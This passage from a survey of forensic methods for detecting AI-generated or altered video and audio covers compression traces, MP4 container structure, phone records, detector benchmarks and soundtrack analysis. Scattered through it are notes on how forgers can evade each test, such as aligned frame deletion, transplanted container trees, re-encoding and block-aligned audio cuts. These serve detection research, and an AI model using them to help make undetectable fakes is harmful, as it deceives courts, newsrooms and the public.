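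A forger can avoid the pattern by deleting frames in multiples of 12, which keeps the groups aligned. The pattern also appears throughout a video when an honest user trims five frames from the beginning. Many modern encoders vary the length of their groups, for instance by starting a new one when the scene changes, which makes the jumps irregular and harder to find. Later methods instead use evidence of how the encoder handled each block. Where an old I-frame has become a P-frame, the encoder usually copies fewer blocks unchanged and codes more from scratch.

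None of these tests can detect a cut made without recompressing the video. Free programs can copy the compressed frames on either side of a cut directly into a new file, which leaves their coefficients unchanged.

### Generators and compression

A fully generated video may have been compressed only once. Someone who runs LTX-2 at home can take its uncompressed frames and encode them with settings close to a phone's. A test for double compression would correctly find none. Against AI, the test is mostly useful for detecting partly altered videos, where the forger starts with footage that a phone has already compressed.

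Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rhythm of Generated Video*, looked for a compression trace left by the generator itself. Many generators decode their latents in chunks. CogVideoX and Wan2.2 turn each latent after the first into four frames, and LTX-Video, a predecessor of LTX-2, turns each into eight. Gan and colleagues reasoned that most of a chunk's new content should appear at its start, so an encoder should need extra bits every fourth or eighth frame.

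They took 20 camera clips and used each of the three models to generate a video from the first frame of each clip. They then compressed all the videos with the same fixed settings and measured how strongly the bits per frame pulsed at the expected interval compared with nearby intervals. A score of about 1 means no pulse. The median score was 27 to 29 for CogVideoX and Wan2.2, 6.1 for LTX-Video, and 1.1 to 1.4 for the matching camera clips. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.94.

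To find the cause, Gan and colleagues passed the camera clips through each generator's encoder and decoder without generating anything. CogVideoX's encoder and decoder raised the median score from 1.4 to 87. This supports their explanation, but it also means a real recording could acquire the pulse from an AI tool that only sharpened it or removed a passer-by. Dropping frames from camera clips to match a generator's frame rate also produced a false peak at every fourth frame.

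The pulse is not yet much use on files from the internet. The kind of compression that services use for delivery erased it in 14 of 15 cases. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues similarly found in *Seeing What Matters* (2025) that ordinary compression removes most of the high-frequency patterns that generators leave. Of four commercial generators, only Grok's showed a strong pulse. A classifier that used the size of every frame still identified the correct generator in 89% of H.264 files, but that test included no camera footage. When Gan and colleagues used their classifiers to separate camera clips from generated ones, using 16-frame extracts of equal size, accuracy fell to between 70% and 74%. A detector that used the pixels reached 90.5%.

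### The tree inside an MP4 file

Examiners can check a video's container even when nobody has altered the compressed frames. An MP4 file is a tree of labelled boxes, also known as atoms. The first box identifies the file type and which players can read it. Another holds the compressed pictures and sound, and a third, the movie box, holds the index a player needs to find each frame. The movie box also contains a branch for each track and fields for dates, duration and language. The standard gives manufacturers a lot of freedom over the order of the boxes, the optional fields and any boxes of their own, so phone brands, editing programs and platforms build recognisably different trees.

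Examiners used to compare these trees by hand. Iuliani, Shullani and colleagues (2019), in *A Video Forensic Framework for the Unsupervised Analysis of MP4-Like File Container*, automated the comparison and tested it on 578 smartphone videos. Their software measures how much a questioned file's tree differs from a reference file's, and uses likelihood ratios to estimate the phone's brand. For example, a field that appears in 90% of one brand's files and 3% of everyone else's has a ratio of 30. If the same phone software always writes two such fields together, they should count only once, because multiplying their ratios to get 900 would exaggerate the evidence.

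Yang, Baracchi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient video integrity analysis through container characterization*, built a much larger test. They took four untouched videos from each of 35 phones and made nine altered copies of each video, with changes such as cutting it or changing its speed or date. They then put all 1,400 files through Facebook, TikTok, Weibo and YouTube, which brought the total to 7,000. Their classifier uses a short series of checks on which fields a file contains, so an examiner can see the reason for each decision. They always tested it on files from a phone that was not in its training data.

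On files that had not been uploaded, the classifier separated untouched videos from altered ones with a balanced accuracy of 98.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. The method from 2019 reached 85% on the same files. Yang and colleagues' classifier also identified the editing program, or the absence of one, with 97.6% accuracy. It recognised files that a program had cut without recompressing them, which the coefficient tests would miss.

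The average includes one phone, the only Sony, on which the classifier did no better than guessing because it had not been trained on any Sony files. Forensic Focus' *How To Check Video Integrity By Detecting Double Encoding With VPF Analysis* warns of the same problem in casework. If a file matches nothing in the reference collection, somebody may have altered it, or the collection may lack that phone. A new version of the phone's operating system can also change the tree, so the best reference is a fresh recording from the same phone with the same software.

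These results are also old and concern conventional edits. *MTN* (2023) applied a neural network to the same collection and reported that it resisted attacks better than earlier methods, but the collection predates today's video generators.

### Files from current generators

TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) bought 605 videos from 19 commercial generators to find out whether customers could tell if a reseller had substituted a cheaper model. Its study, *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, published in November 2026, examined what each file could establish about its origin. It also measures how much generators differ in the way they package their videos.

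The researchers had 60 videos from each of six of the models, and trained a classifier to identify which model made a video using only the file's structure and compression statistics. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| State of the file | Correct model |
|---|---|
| As delivered | 83.9% |
| As delivered, ignoring provenance records | 83.3% |
| Same compressed frames in a new container | 77.5% |
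| Compressed again with uniform settings | 45.3% |

Some clues are simple file settings. When asked for 720-line video, Kling 3.0 Std returned silent 1080-line clips of exactly 121 frames at 24 frames a second, while Wan 3.0 returned 150 frames at 30 a second with sound. Such settings could not distinguish Wan 3.0 from its Prime version. A forger can change most of them with any editing program, and a service can change them quickly. When TokenRhythm bought another clip from each of six of the generators eight days later, one had started attaching a new provenance record.

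The test compared generators with one another and included no phone recordings, so it doesn't show how often a structural check would mistake a phone video for AI. The high scores reported for telling real videos from generated ones are misleading. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, counted the I-, P- and B-frames in four public collections of real and generated videos. The counts alone separated the two with an AUC between 0.84 and nearly 1.00.

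The score mostly reflected differences in clip length, frame rate and compression rather than signs of AI generation. In GenVidBench, one of the four collections, the median real clip had 250 frames and the median generated clip had 16. The real and generated clips also had different frame rates. When Cakiroglu and colleagues compressed every clip with one fixed pattern of frame types and compared equal lengths, the AUC fell to 0.5. A ten-second generated clip compressed with a phone's settings would not have shown these differences.

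Many generators record a video's origin in its metadata. Of TokenRhythm's 19 models, 18 attached a provenance record, either Content Credentials or the label that a Chinese standard prescribes. But copying the video into a new container with FFmpeg, a common tool, removed both kinds by default, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a video is real.

When a label is present, it also needs careful interpretation. In Amped Software's *Deepfake Forensics Workflow for Video Analysis*, Massimo Iuliani, who co-wrote both container studies and now works for the company, discusses a clip tagged as AI-generated. Like a SynthID mark, the tag may mean only that somebody used an AI tool to edit or export a real video. The clip's creation date is all zeros, which looks suspicious but proves nothing, since some devices never fill in that field.

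### Changing a date, a tree and a histogram

Ordinary metadata is the easiest part of a file to falsify. Yang and colleagues used a single command in ExifTool, a free program, to set the dates in their test videos to noon on 5 November 1986. But on iPhone files, the program also changed the file's structure by adding a block of metadata that untouched videos lacked, and the classifier could detect the edit by checking for that block alone.

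Dasara Shullani, another co-author of both studies, argues in a PhD thesis that changes to the order and values of these boxes are harder to hide than changes to ordinary metadata. But a programmer can still hide them without great difficulty by using a genuine file from the right phone as a template and writing the generated video into an almost identical tree. The index has to match the new frames and the compression settings have to match the phone's, but once someone has written a tool to do this, other forgers can use it without understanding the format.

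Metadata is easy to change, though hard to change without disturbing something else. Coefficient statistics are harder to repair because the coefficients encode the picture itself. Altering thousands of them by hand to fill an empty bin would change the image and might leave new irregularities. Compressing the video again is much simpler. In the earlier example, a third compression with a step of 20 would leave no bin empty, although the counts might still be uneven. The forger would do better to start from a generator's uncompressed frames, which is fairly easy and avoids the problem.

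An examiner can use file structure to test a file's claimed history. If a witness says the file came straight off an iPhone but its structure matches Adobe Premiere's output, that account is wrong or incomplete, even if every frame is genuine. A clean structure doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, because it is also consistent with a structure carefully transplanted from another file, a staged scene, or a phone that filmed a generated video on a screen. Forgery can disturb the structure, but so can trimming a video before sending it.

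### Records on the phone

An examiner who has the phone can check the file against the phone's database of photos and videos. On an iPhone, this database normally records when a video was made and when it entered the library, and often which app saved it. Android's media database holds similar information. If a file's metadata gives 3 May as the recording date but the database shows that a messaging app added it on 19 May, the phone probably received the video rather than recording it.

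Phones also create thumbnails for their galleries, and these may outlast the videos. A thumbnail that doesn't match the current file's opening frame suggests that somebody replaced or trimmed the video. File names can also help, because many phones number their recordings in order. A video numbered between two photographs from yesterday afternoon casts doubt on a claim that its owner recorded it this morning.

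A phone's system logs may show that the camera app was open at 21:14 and that the phone was unlocked and moving. They may also show that a video generator or editing program was in use that evening. Some of these logs last only days or weeks, so police who wait a month to copy the phone may lose them. A cloud backup can supply an earlier copy of the video and an upload time recorded by the provider, which the phone's owner cannot easily change.

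A forger with technical skill and full access to the phone can edit its databases. To avoid detection, the forger would have to make the media database, thumbnails, logs and cloud records agree, and some of these are beyond the forger's access. But the records vary between models and system versions, and ordinary events such as moving to a new phone or restoring a backup can change dates and remove logs. An examiner should therefore reproduce the claimed sequence of events on a similar phone before treating a discrepancy as suspicious.

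The phone's records are also little help in detecting a video filmed from a screen, because the camera app really was open at 21:14 and the phone saved the file.

### What an upload leaves

Platforms destroy most of this structure because they compress the video again and build a new container. On uploaded copies, the balanced accuracy of Yang and colleagues' classifier fell from 98.5% to 80% for TikTok, 79% for Weibo, 76% for Facebook and 60% for YouTube. It classified many altered videos as untouched. After YouTube processed them, files from two different programs, Avidemux and ExifTool, had the same container tree.

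The new container does identify the platform. In a test that mixed uploaded videos with other files, the classifier matched every uploaded video to the correct one of four services. If someone submits a file as the original recording and it has TikTok's structure, it is a download. The footage may still be real, but the examiner has a good reason to ask for the file that was uploaded to TikTok. Platforms change their software, so the examiner should upload a test video, download it and compare its structure with that of the submitted file, rather than rely on references from 2020.

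The coefficients of a downloaded copy mainly reflect the platform's compression. If the platform compressed the video lightly, uneven bins or jumps in prediction error may survive from an earlier compression. These traces show only that the video had been compressed before, which is true of nearly every phone recording on the internet. An examiner can often learn more by asking the platform which account uploaded the video and when, or by finding the person who first posted it and asking for the phone.

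## How well do trained detectors work on video as it circulates?

Once an upload has stripped out the original file structure, an examiner with only the downloaded copy has to work mostly from the pixels. Many automatic detectors need only the pixels. Their developers usually train a neural network on thousands of real and generated videos until its scores separate the two. The trained detector can check a clip in seconds without the phone, the original file or any outside record. That would suit newsrooms and platforms, provided it works on video that people have already shared.

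### Patterns from the decoder

The latents inside a video generator are much smaller than the finished frames, so the decoder has to enlarge them. In Pyramid Flow, an open video model, the decoder enlarges them eightfold in height, width and time. A decoder applies the same small filters at every position, so any unevenness in those filters repeats at regular intervals across the picture.

Suppose a decoder doubles the width of a picture and sets every second pixel half a brightness level too high. Nobody would see the difference, but the error repeats every two pixels. A Fourier transform measures the strength of each repeating pattern, so it combines these tiny errors into one sharp peak.

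Corvi and colleagues looked for such peaks in videos from several generators. They subtracted a denoised copy of each video from the original, much as an examiner does to measure a sensor fingerprint. They then averaged the spectra of what remained across 150 videos. The generated videos had clear peaks, both within frames and over time, that the real videos lacked.

Compression removed most of these peaks, including all the temporal ones, and added new horizontal and vertical peaks to both real and generated videos. Diagonal patterns of medium to fine detail, such as a faint checkerboard, survived best. They appeared even in videos from NOVA, a generator that works quite differently from ordinary diffusion models.

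### Training WaveRep on rebuilt videos

Corvi and colleagues built their detector, WaveRep, around these diagonal patterns. They used Pyramid Flow to make two fakes for each of 1,700 real videos, one generated from the video's caption and the other made by passing the video through Pyramid Flow's encoder and decoder. This rebuilt copy looks like the original but carries the decoder's traces, so the network can't tell the two apart by subject or camera movement.

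They also used wavelets, which split a frame into bands of coarser and finer detail in different directions. For a block of four pixels, with a and b above c and d, the finest diagonal band stores

(a − b − c + d) / 2

A checkerboard with +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row gives 2. Vertical stripes, with +1 and −1 in both rows, give 0.

During training, the software sometimes replaced bands in a fake video with the matching bands from the real one but still labelled the result fake. It swapped various combinations of the coarse, horizontal and vertical bands, but never the finer diagonal ones. A network that relied on the swapped bands would misclassify these examples, so training pushed it towards the patterns that compression tends to preserve.

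On four recent generators, ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. Adding the rebuilt videos raised this to 88.2%, and also swapping bands raised it to 91.8%, so most of the improvement came from the rebuilt videos. Across 15 generators, WaveRep averaged 94.3% and the next best detector 84.0%, although WaveRep's training data included only one generator, Pyramid Flow.

### Measuring how evenly a video changes

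In *D3*, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025) tried to detect generated videos by looking for movement that changes too evenly. Movement in real scenes tends to speed up and slow down irregularly because many things affect it at once. Generators at the time produced smoother changes.

D3 takes up to two seconds of video at eight frames a second. An existing recognition network turns each frame k into a list of numbers, F_k, that describes its content. The software then calculates

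d_k = distance between F_k and F_(k+1)

c_k = d_k − d_(k−1)

The score is the standard deviation of the c values, and a low score suggests a generated video. For example, a phone clip with distances of 5, 9, 4 and 8 would have changes of +4, −5 and +4, and a standard deviation of about 4.2. A generated clip with distances of 6, 6.5, 7 and 7 would have changes of +0.5, +0.5 and 0, and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

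D3 isn't trained on fakes, so its developers don't have to collect examples from each new generator. They reported an average AUC of 0.98 across ten generators and only a small drop in performance after blur or JPEG compression. Their reasoning draws on Newtonian mechanics, but D3's score doesn't measure the acceleration of any object. A flickering lamp or a refocusing lens can also change the score.

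D3 did badly on Text2Video-Zero, an early generator. Zheng and colleagues blame its incoherent frames, which make the videos as jumpy as real ones. The frame rate may also have contributed, because the generator produces four frames a second and sampling eight times a second could pick each frame twice. The distances between sampled frames would then alternate between zero and a large jump.

*Latent Advection Deficit* (Umar, Sahar and colleagues, 2026) first removes the changes that ordinary movement explains. Its software estimates how each part of the picture moved and shifts the previous frame's latent to match. It then divides the remaining difference by the total change between the two frames. A texture that drifts across a wall, or an object that changes shape, should leave a larger remainder.

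This ratio is at best a useful clue. On 967 clips it had an AUC of 0.79, or 0.83 when combined with three other measures of motion. A single re-encoding hardly affected it. But in a smaller test with 32 fakes, catching about 90% of them meant wrongly flagging 26% of the real clips. When Umar and colleagues reduced the frame rate to ten frames a second, the ratio did no better than chance.

### How frame rates and codecs inflated earlier scores

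A high score on a test collection doesn't prove that a detector has found signs of AI. *GenVidBench* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 6.78 million videos and was the largest such collection at the time. The real videos run at 30 frames a second, but most of the generated ones in the test set run at 4 to 12, so a detector could tell many of them apart by frame rate alone.

Suppose a detector examines 16 consecutive frames. They cover about half a second of a real video at 30 frames a second, but four seconds of a generated clip at four frames a second. A walking person moves much further between frames in the generated clip, so the detector can tell the two apart without learning anything about generators. A forger can remove this clue by exporting the fake at 30 frames a second.

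Codecs can mislead a detector in the same way. Corvi and colleagues refused to test on the DVF collection because its real videos used an older codec, MPEG-4 Part 2, while most of its fakes used H.264. MM-Det, a detector trained on DVF, had a balanced accuracy of 42% on their test videos, which is worse than guessing. It reached 72% after being retrained on Pyramid Flow's videos with matching codecs. The same kind of mismatch produced the near-perfect scores that Cakiroglu and colleagues got from frame types alone.

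Some of Ni and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. DeMamba, one of the detectors they tested, classified 85.5% of the videos correctly. It detected almost all the clips from CogVideo, which ran at four frames a second, but only one of the 51 from OpenAI's Sora and a third of the 264 from Kling. Sora and Kling were the only generators in the test set that matched the real videos' frame rate. They were also among the most advanced, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered more.

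A low frame rate can also make a real video look fake. When Umar and colleagues dropped every second frame from real clips, the average share of unexplained change rose from 0.43 to 0.62.

Detectors can also fail on video from generators they weren't trained on. Ni and colleagues trained a network on clips from one generator at a time. Each trained version was right about 97% of the time or more on new clips from the same generator, but the one trained on Pika was right only 55% of the time on clips from Stable Video Diffusion.

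*G2VD* (2026) reports 91.9% accuracy on GenVidBench, 25 percentage points above the best earlier method in its comparison. But the new training method lowered the same network's accuracy on real videos from 93.6% to 79.9%, which means it wrongly flagged about one real video in five.

### Ten thousand reposted videos

Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark, Reality Perception Gap, to remove these shortcuts and resemble what people see online. It contains 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. More than half of the source footage came from YouTube videos of crime, disasters, surveillance and war, subjects where a convincing fake could do the most harm.

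Some of the fakes are new clips that a current generator such as LTX-2 made from a real video's first frame and a caption. Others are partly altered videos with a different person, new lighting or an added continuation. Liu and colleagues matched the lengths of real and fake clips, converted them all to 24 frames a second and deleted the metadata. They kept the correct answers on their own server so nobody could train a detector on them.

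They then put every clip through simulated uploads to WeChat, WhatsApp, TikTok, RedNote, Instagram and X. Of the clips, 40% went through one upload, 30% through five, 20% through ten and 10% through twenty, with a mixture of platforms.

None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives results for five of them. Its last two columns use the threshold that came with each detector.

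| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught at 1% false positives | Fakes caught at own threshold | Real videos flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.69 | 1.3% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 0.65 | 3.0% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| WaveRep | 0.64 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Skyra-RL | 0.60 | 11.4% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| FIRE | 0.55 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

FIRE labelled every video fake, real ones included, so its detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Ivy-xDetector and Skyra-RL use vision-language models, which produce a verdict on a video with a written explanation. Hou and colleagues expect such models to become more important as low-level flaws disappear, because they can be used to check whether the events shown make sense.

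To find out what caused the failures, Liu and colleagues tested four detectors on the same videos before and after reposting. WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five re-encodings because the platforms' codecs erased the patterns it relies on. Its overall AUC was higher, at 0.64, probably because 40% of the clips had been uploaded only once. D3's AUC stayed near 0.69 throughout, so it was inaccurate on these videos even before they were reposted.

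Skyra-RL, by contrast, was weakened more by unfamiliar generators and subjects than by compression. Its AUC was 0.74 on an older benchmark but 0.63 on the new videos before any reposting, and reposting lowered it by a further 0.06.

Ordinary camera faults also caused false alarms. Some of the real videos showed a lens hunting for focus, skew from a rolling shutter, coloured fringes or heavy sensor noise. At D3's own threshold, its false positive rate on these videos was 39 percentage points higher than on other real videos. This is a little surprising, since D3 treats jumpy changes as a sign of real video. A slow change of focus in a still scene might be smooth enough for D3 to classify the video as generated. These faults are common in phone footage, including video that witnesses record at night.

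The subject of the video made more difference to the detectors that use vision-language models. Ivy-xDetector's detection rate was about a third as high on fake surveillance, war, crime and disaster footage as on other fakes, and Skyra-RL's was 13 percentage points lower. Liu and colleagues point out that real footage of such events is often chaotic and poor in quality too, so these traits are less suspicious in a fake.

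Results on partly altered videos varied by detector and by type of alteration. Ivy-xDetector was the best at finding changed lighting, which most of the others missed, but did no better than chance on videos with an added continuation. The four detectors with the highest AUCs all did much worse on these continuations than on other fakes, while some of the weaker detectors did better.

People didn't do any better. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 of the clips, 12 of them fake. Together they were right 54.7% of the time, almost the same as the 54.5% they would have scored by calling every clip fake. They wrongly called about a third of the real clips AI-generated. The specialists scored slightly lower than the students, though that comparison is weak with so few clips and specialists. Nothing in the results suggests that a newsroom could fix the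 detectors' errors by having somebody watch the videos.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and checks them with a detector that catches 14% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos. That is roughly WaveRep's performance on the benchmark. The detector flags 14 fakes and 9 real videos, so about 61% of its flags are correct. The other 86 fakes are among the 977 videos it passes, so 8.8% of those are fake, compared with 10% before the check. If fakes were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

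At its own threshold, D3 would catch 74 of the 100 fakes but also flag 395 of the 900 real videos, so about one flag in six would be correct. A newsroom with enough staff to examine almost half the videos it received might use D3 to decide which to examine first, but it could not publish the results as findings.

In a lawsuit, the other evidence may suggest a 50% chance that a video is fake. The first detector is 14 times as likely to flag a fake as a real video, so a flag would raise that probability to about 93%. The absence of a flag would lower it only to 46%. Both figures depend on the disputed video resembling those in the benchmark. The detector's error rates could be quite different if the camera kept refocusing or the footage came from an old security camera.

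### Could better training close the gap?

The benchmark was arguably hard on the detectors. Liu and colleagues simulated the uploads with ordinary encoding software instead of sending the videos through the platforms. They also tested every detector as released, without retraining it on reposted video. The results therefore measure how well the software available in 2026 performed, not the most that a detector could find in the same pixels.

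There is some evidence that retraining helps with new generators. For *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) used five open models to make 6,815 videos of people. They based each prompt on a description of a real video so that the real and generated clips would show similar scenes. They then tested nine detectors designed for older face manipulations.

The detectors' AUC was on average 0.29 lower on the generated videos than on the older fakes, even though both comparisons used the same real videos. One detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.40. Heavy compression lowered the AUC of the two best detectors by a further 0.32 and 0.34.

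Leotta and colleagues next retrained eight of the detectors on the new videos, and seven reached an AUC above 0.97. Separately, they trained the eight detectors on videos from three of the generators and tested them on videos from the other two. The average AUC was 0.94, so some of what the detectors learned carried over to new generators.

Some of that success could come from another shortcut, telling videos apart by their compression. Many of the real videos came from YouTube, which compresses every upload, while the generated ones came straight from the models. The retrained detectors also did little better than chance on the older face manipulations, with an average AUC of 0.56, so an examiner who doesn't know how a video was faked would need detectors for both kinds of fake. The compression results come from the detectors before retraining, so they don't show whether a retrained detector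 would still work on a video that has been uploaded five times.

Liu and colleagues recommend training on reposted video, which could at best teach a network to use the traces that survive an upload. They also suggest combining detectors, since WaveRep, D3 and Ivy-xDetector fail on different videos. Whether that works depends on how independent the detectors' errors are.

NVIDIA, the chip company, already sells its Synthetic Video Detector to broadcasters and other media companies. The detector gives each video a score from 0 for real to 1 for synthetic. On the product page, NVIDIA (2026) cites WaveRep, which some of its researchers helped to develop. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new Synthetic Video Detector can identify fake AI videos* reports the company's accuracy figures from the July 2026 launch, which were 92% on uncompressed video, 87% at a compression setting of 15% and 82% at 50%.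 In September NVIDIA (2026) said that accuracy had risen to 99.3% for videos generated from text and 97.7% for those generated from an image.

These figures are much higher than anything in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but NVIDIA's detector was not among the 18 they tested. Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform* notes that at launch the company gave no false positive rate, false negative rate or results for individual generators. NVIDIA says on its product page that it deliberately biased the detector towards false positives for safety.

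That bias matters because very different detectors can have the same accuracy. A detector that catches 96% of fakes and wrongly flags 12% of real videos is 92% accurate on equal numbers of each. Among the newsroom's 1,000 videos, it would flag 96 fakes and 108 real videos. The September figures may be even less informative about false alarms. If NVIDIA calculated them only from generated clips, they are detection rates, and a program that labeled every video fake would score 100%.

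## What can the soundtrack reveal?

WaveRep and D3 examine only a video's frames. The sound comes through a different sensor and codec, so it can hold evidence that the picture lacks. Examiners can look for cuts, traces of the microphone and the room, and signs of an artificial voice. Mismatches between sound and picture used to expose many fakes, but generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 now produce the two together.

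### Cuts in the background

Between words, a microphone still picks up background noise such as traffic or a fan, and its electronics add a faint hiss. Removing a sentence joins two moments with slightly different backgrounds. The examiner measures the level and spectrum of the background in the pauses and looks for a sudden change. If the traffic noise drops by 6 decibels, to about half its amplitude, between two words and nothing in the picture explains it, the recording may have been cut there.

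Steady tones allow a more precise test. The whine of a fan follows

s(t) = A sin(2πft + φ)

where A is its strength, f its frequency and φ its phase, the point in the cycle where it starts. If the fan whines at 200 hertz and a forger removes 1.203 seconds, the missing stretch held 240.6 cycles, so the whine jumps by 0.6 of a cycle at the cut. A careful forger can remove a whole number of cycles, but that becomes harder if a refrigerator is humming at an unrelated frequency. Mains hum is often the steadiest tone in a recording, and examiners can also compare it with records of the grid.

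The sound codec leaves a trace too. AAC, the usual sound codec in MP4 files, processes sound 1,024 samples at a time, or about 21 milliseconds at 48,000 samples a second. Like a video codec, it rounds frequency coefficients, many of them to zero. If an examiner divides the decoded sound into blocks at the same positions and calculates the coefficients again, those values are still close to zero. If the blocks start one sample later, most of the near-zero values disappear.

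The examiner can therefore try all 1,024 starting positions and find the one that the codec used. If somebody removes a sentence and saves the file again, that position usually changes at the cut. A cut of random length would leave it unchanged about one time in 1,024. Strong recompression by a platform can hide the pattern, and a forger who cuts exactly between blocks leaves the position unchanged.

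These tests don't depend on how the forger made the new material, so they can also expose a cloned voice inserted into a real recording. They detect nothing if a generator produced the whole soundtrack in one pass. Phones can cause false alarms, because noise suppression turns the background down between words and automatic gain changes the level when somebody shouts. The examiner needs test recordings from the same phone and app to know which jumps are normal.

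If a radio was playing in the room, the examiner can find cuts by comparing the recording with the published song. If four seconds of the song are missing, four seconds of the recording were cut. But music added after the editing plays on across the cuts and hides them.

### The microphone and the room

A simple model of a recording is

y = s ∗ h ∗ m + n

where s is the original sound, h is the effect of the room, m is the effect of the microphone and the phone's processing, and n is noise. The star stands for convolution, which here means that the room adds echoes to the sound and the microphone then strengthens some pitches and weakens others.

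To study the microphone, the examiner averages the spectrum over a long stretch of speech and compares it with test recordings from the phone. For example, a sharp loss of bass below a certain frequency might match the filter that the phone uses to reduce wind noise. Phones of the same model have similar microphones and the same software, so a match is better evidence of the model than of the individual phone. A sentence with a different frequency response from those around it may have come from another recording.

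The room's main trace is reverberation. Acousticians measure it as the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, which they can estimate with Sabine's formula:

T = 0.161 V / A

V is the volume of the room in cubic metres, and A is how much sound its surfaces absorb, expressed as the area of open window, in square metres, that would absorb the same amount. A furnished living room of 50 cubic metres with an absorption of 16 square metres has a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds, while a bare stairwell of the same volume with an absorption of 4 square metres has a reverberation time of 2 seconds. A voice that reverberates for 2 seconds therefore does not fit the furnished room.

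In 2010, Hafiz Malik and Hany Farid proposed using reverberation to detect audio forgeries. An examiner can compare the reverberation in a video's soundtrack with what the visible room should produce. This comparison is rough because the examiner has to guess from the picture how much sound the room absorbs, so a difference between reverberation times of 0.5 and 0.7 seconds means little. An examiner with access to the room can record a clap with the phone from the same position and measure the reverberation directly. A forger with access can do the same and add the measured reverberation to a cloned voice, so a good match is only modest evidence that the speech is genuine.

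Reverberation may be more useful when a forger films a screen. The phone then records the generated soundtrack as it plays from a loudspeaker in a real room, so a supposedly outdoor scene may have the echo of a bedroom. A laptop speaker will also have removed most of the deep bass. The forger could replace the sound afterwards, but that means saving the file again and losing the phone's original file structure.

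### Synthetic voices

Many speech generators first produce a spectrogram, as LTX-2 does, which leaves out phase. The vocoder that turns the spectrogram into sound has to fill in the phase, and may make it too regular or leave odd patterns at high frequencies. The generator may also get the rhythm of speech slightly wrong.

*Less is More* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how detectors have changed. Early ones used features that engineers had chosen by hand, such as cepstral coefficients, a few numbers that summarise how the energy in each short window of speech is spread across frequency bands. These detectors performed badly on new generators and recording conditions. AASIST, from 2022, learns its own features from the raw waveform. For most recent detectors, developers take a network that has already learned the general structure of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio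 and train it further on speech labelled real or fake.

The best-known tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) found that speech from neural vocoders was harder to detect than speech from older methods, whichever codec the organisers used. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes the latest edition, whose organisers crowdsourced both the speech and the attacks to get more varied recordings.

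Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. The best single system in the ASVspoof 5 challenge had a rate of 5.56%. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60% on the same test. If a newsroom received 1,000 recordings, 100 of them fake, a detector with a 3.60% rate would flag about 96 fakes and 32 real recordings, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct.

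That is far better than the video detectors did on reposted clips, but it is an average of very different results. The newer system's error ranged from 0.48% on the easiest of 16 attacks to 7.74% on the hardest. It varied less across codecs, from 2.88% to 4.48%, and was highest under the strongest compression. On another collection, SpoofCeleb, the error was 0.03%, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of detector.

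*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) attributes its detector's errors more to compression than to the attacks. The detector recognised the fakes in ASVspoof 5 almost perfectly but did badly on real speech that codecs had compressed, sometimes severely. Training on speech from the challenge's own source halved the error. The two results are compatible if the newer system had learned to handle compression, which would leave the hardest attacks as its main problem. For an examiner, the older result is more worrying because a detector could label a witness's real voice as fake after a messaging app has compressed it.

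Fakes that people circulate are even harder to detect. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues built Deepfake-Eval-2024, published in 2025, from material that users of social media and of a detection platform had encountered during 2024. It contains 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, in 52 languages. The AUC of openly available detectors was 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on earlier benchmarks, which would take a detector that had scored close to 1.0 down to about 0.5, the level of guessing. Commercial detectors and retrained ones did better, but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

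Speech collections also differ from most soundtracks, which mix voices with footsteps, engines and music. Loud music can hide the faint traces that detectors rely on. Some noise suppression rebuilds a voice with a neural network, which might make a real speaker look synthetic. Missing high frequencies are a simpler clue, because LTX-2's sampling rate cannot represent sound above 12,000 hertz, while phone recordings often contain it. But platforms tend to remove those frequencies to save space, and a forger can add them to a generated clip as hiss.

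### Lips, impacts and distance

A forger who replaces somebody's words also has to change the mouth movements. People close their lips to say "m", "b" or "p", so an open mouth on one of these sounds is suspicious, although the closure may last only two or three frames. Timing alone is a less precise clue. *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026) cites research showing that mouth movements in natural speech begin about 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound, so software usually compares sound and mouth movements over a range of delays.

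*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether a speaker's lip movements match the spoken words. When the false speech was in the speaker's own voice, the detector correctly identified 95.9% of simple "cheapfakes" and 93.4% of fakes made with Wav2Lip. Wav2Lip dates from 2020, so these results show how well the method works on an older kind of fake.

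Impacts give a clearer signal. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so it arrives roughly 3 milliseconds late per metre. If a builder is hammering 60 metres away, the sound of each blow should reach the camera 175 milliseconds after the hammer lands, or about five frames later at 30 frames a second. A soundtrack in which the sound coincides exactly with the visible blow is suspicious, unless somebody put a wireless microphone near the builder or lined up the sound while editing. Some phones also record sound slightly early or late, an offset the examiner can measure by filming a clap at a known distance.

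Bouncing objects allow another check. If a ball takes T seconds between two impacts, it must have risen to a height of

h = gT² / 8

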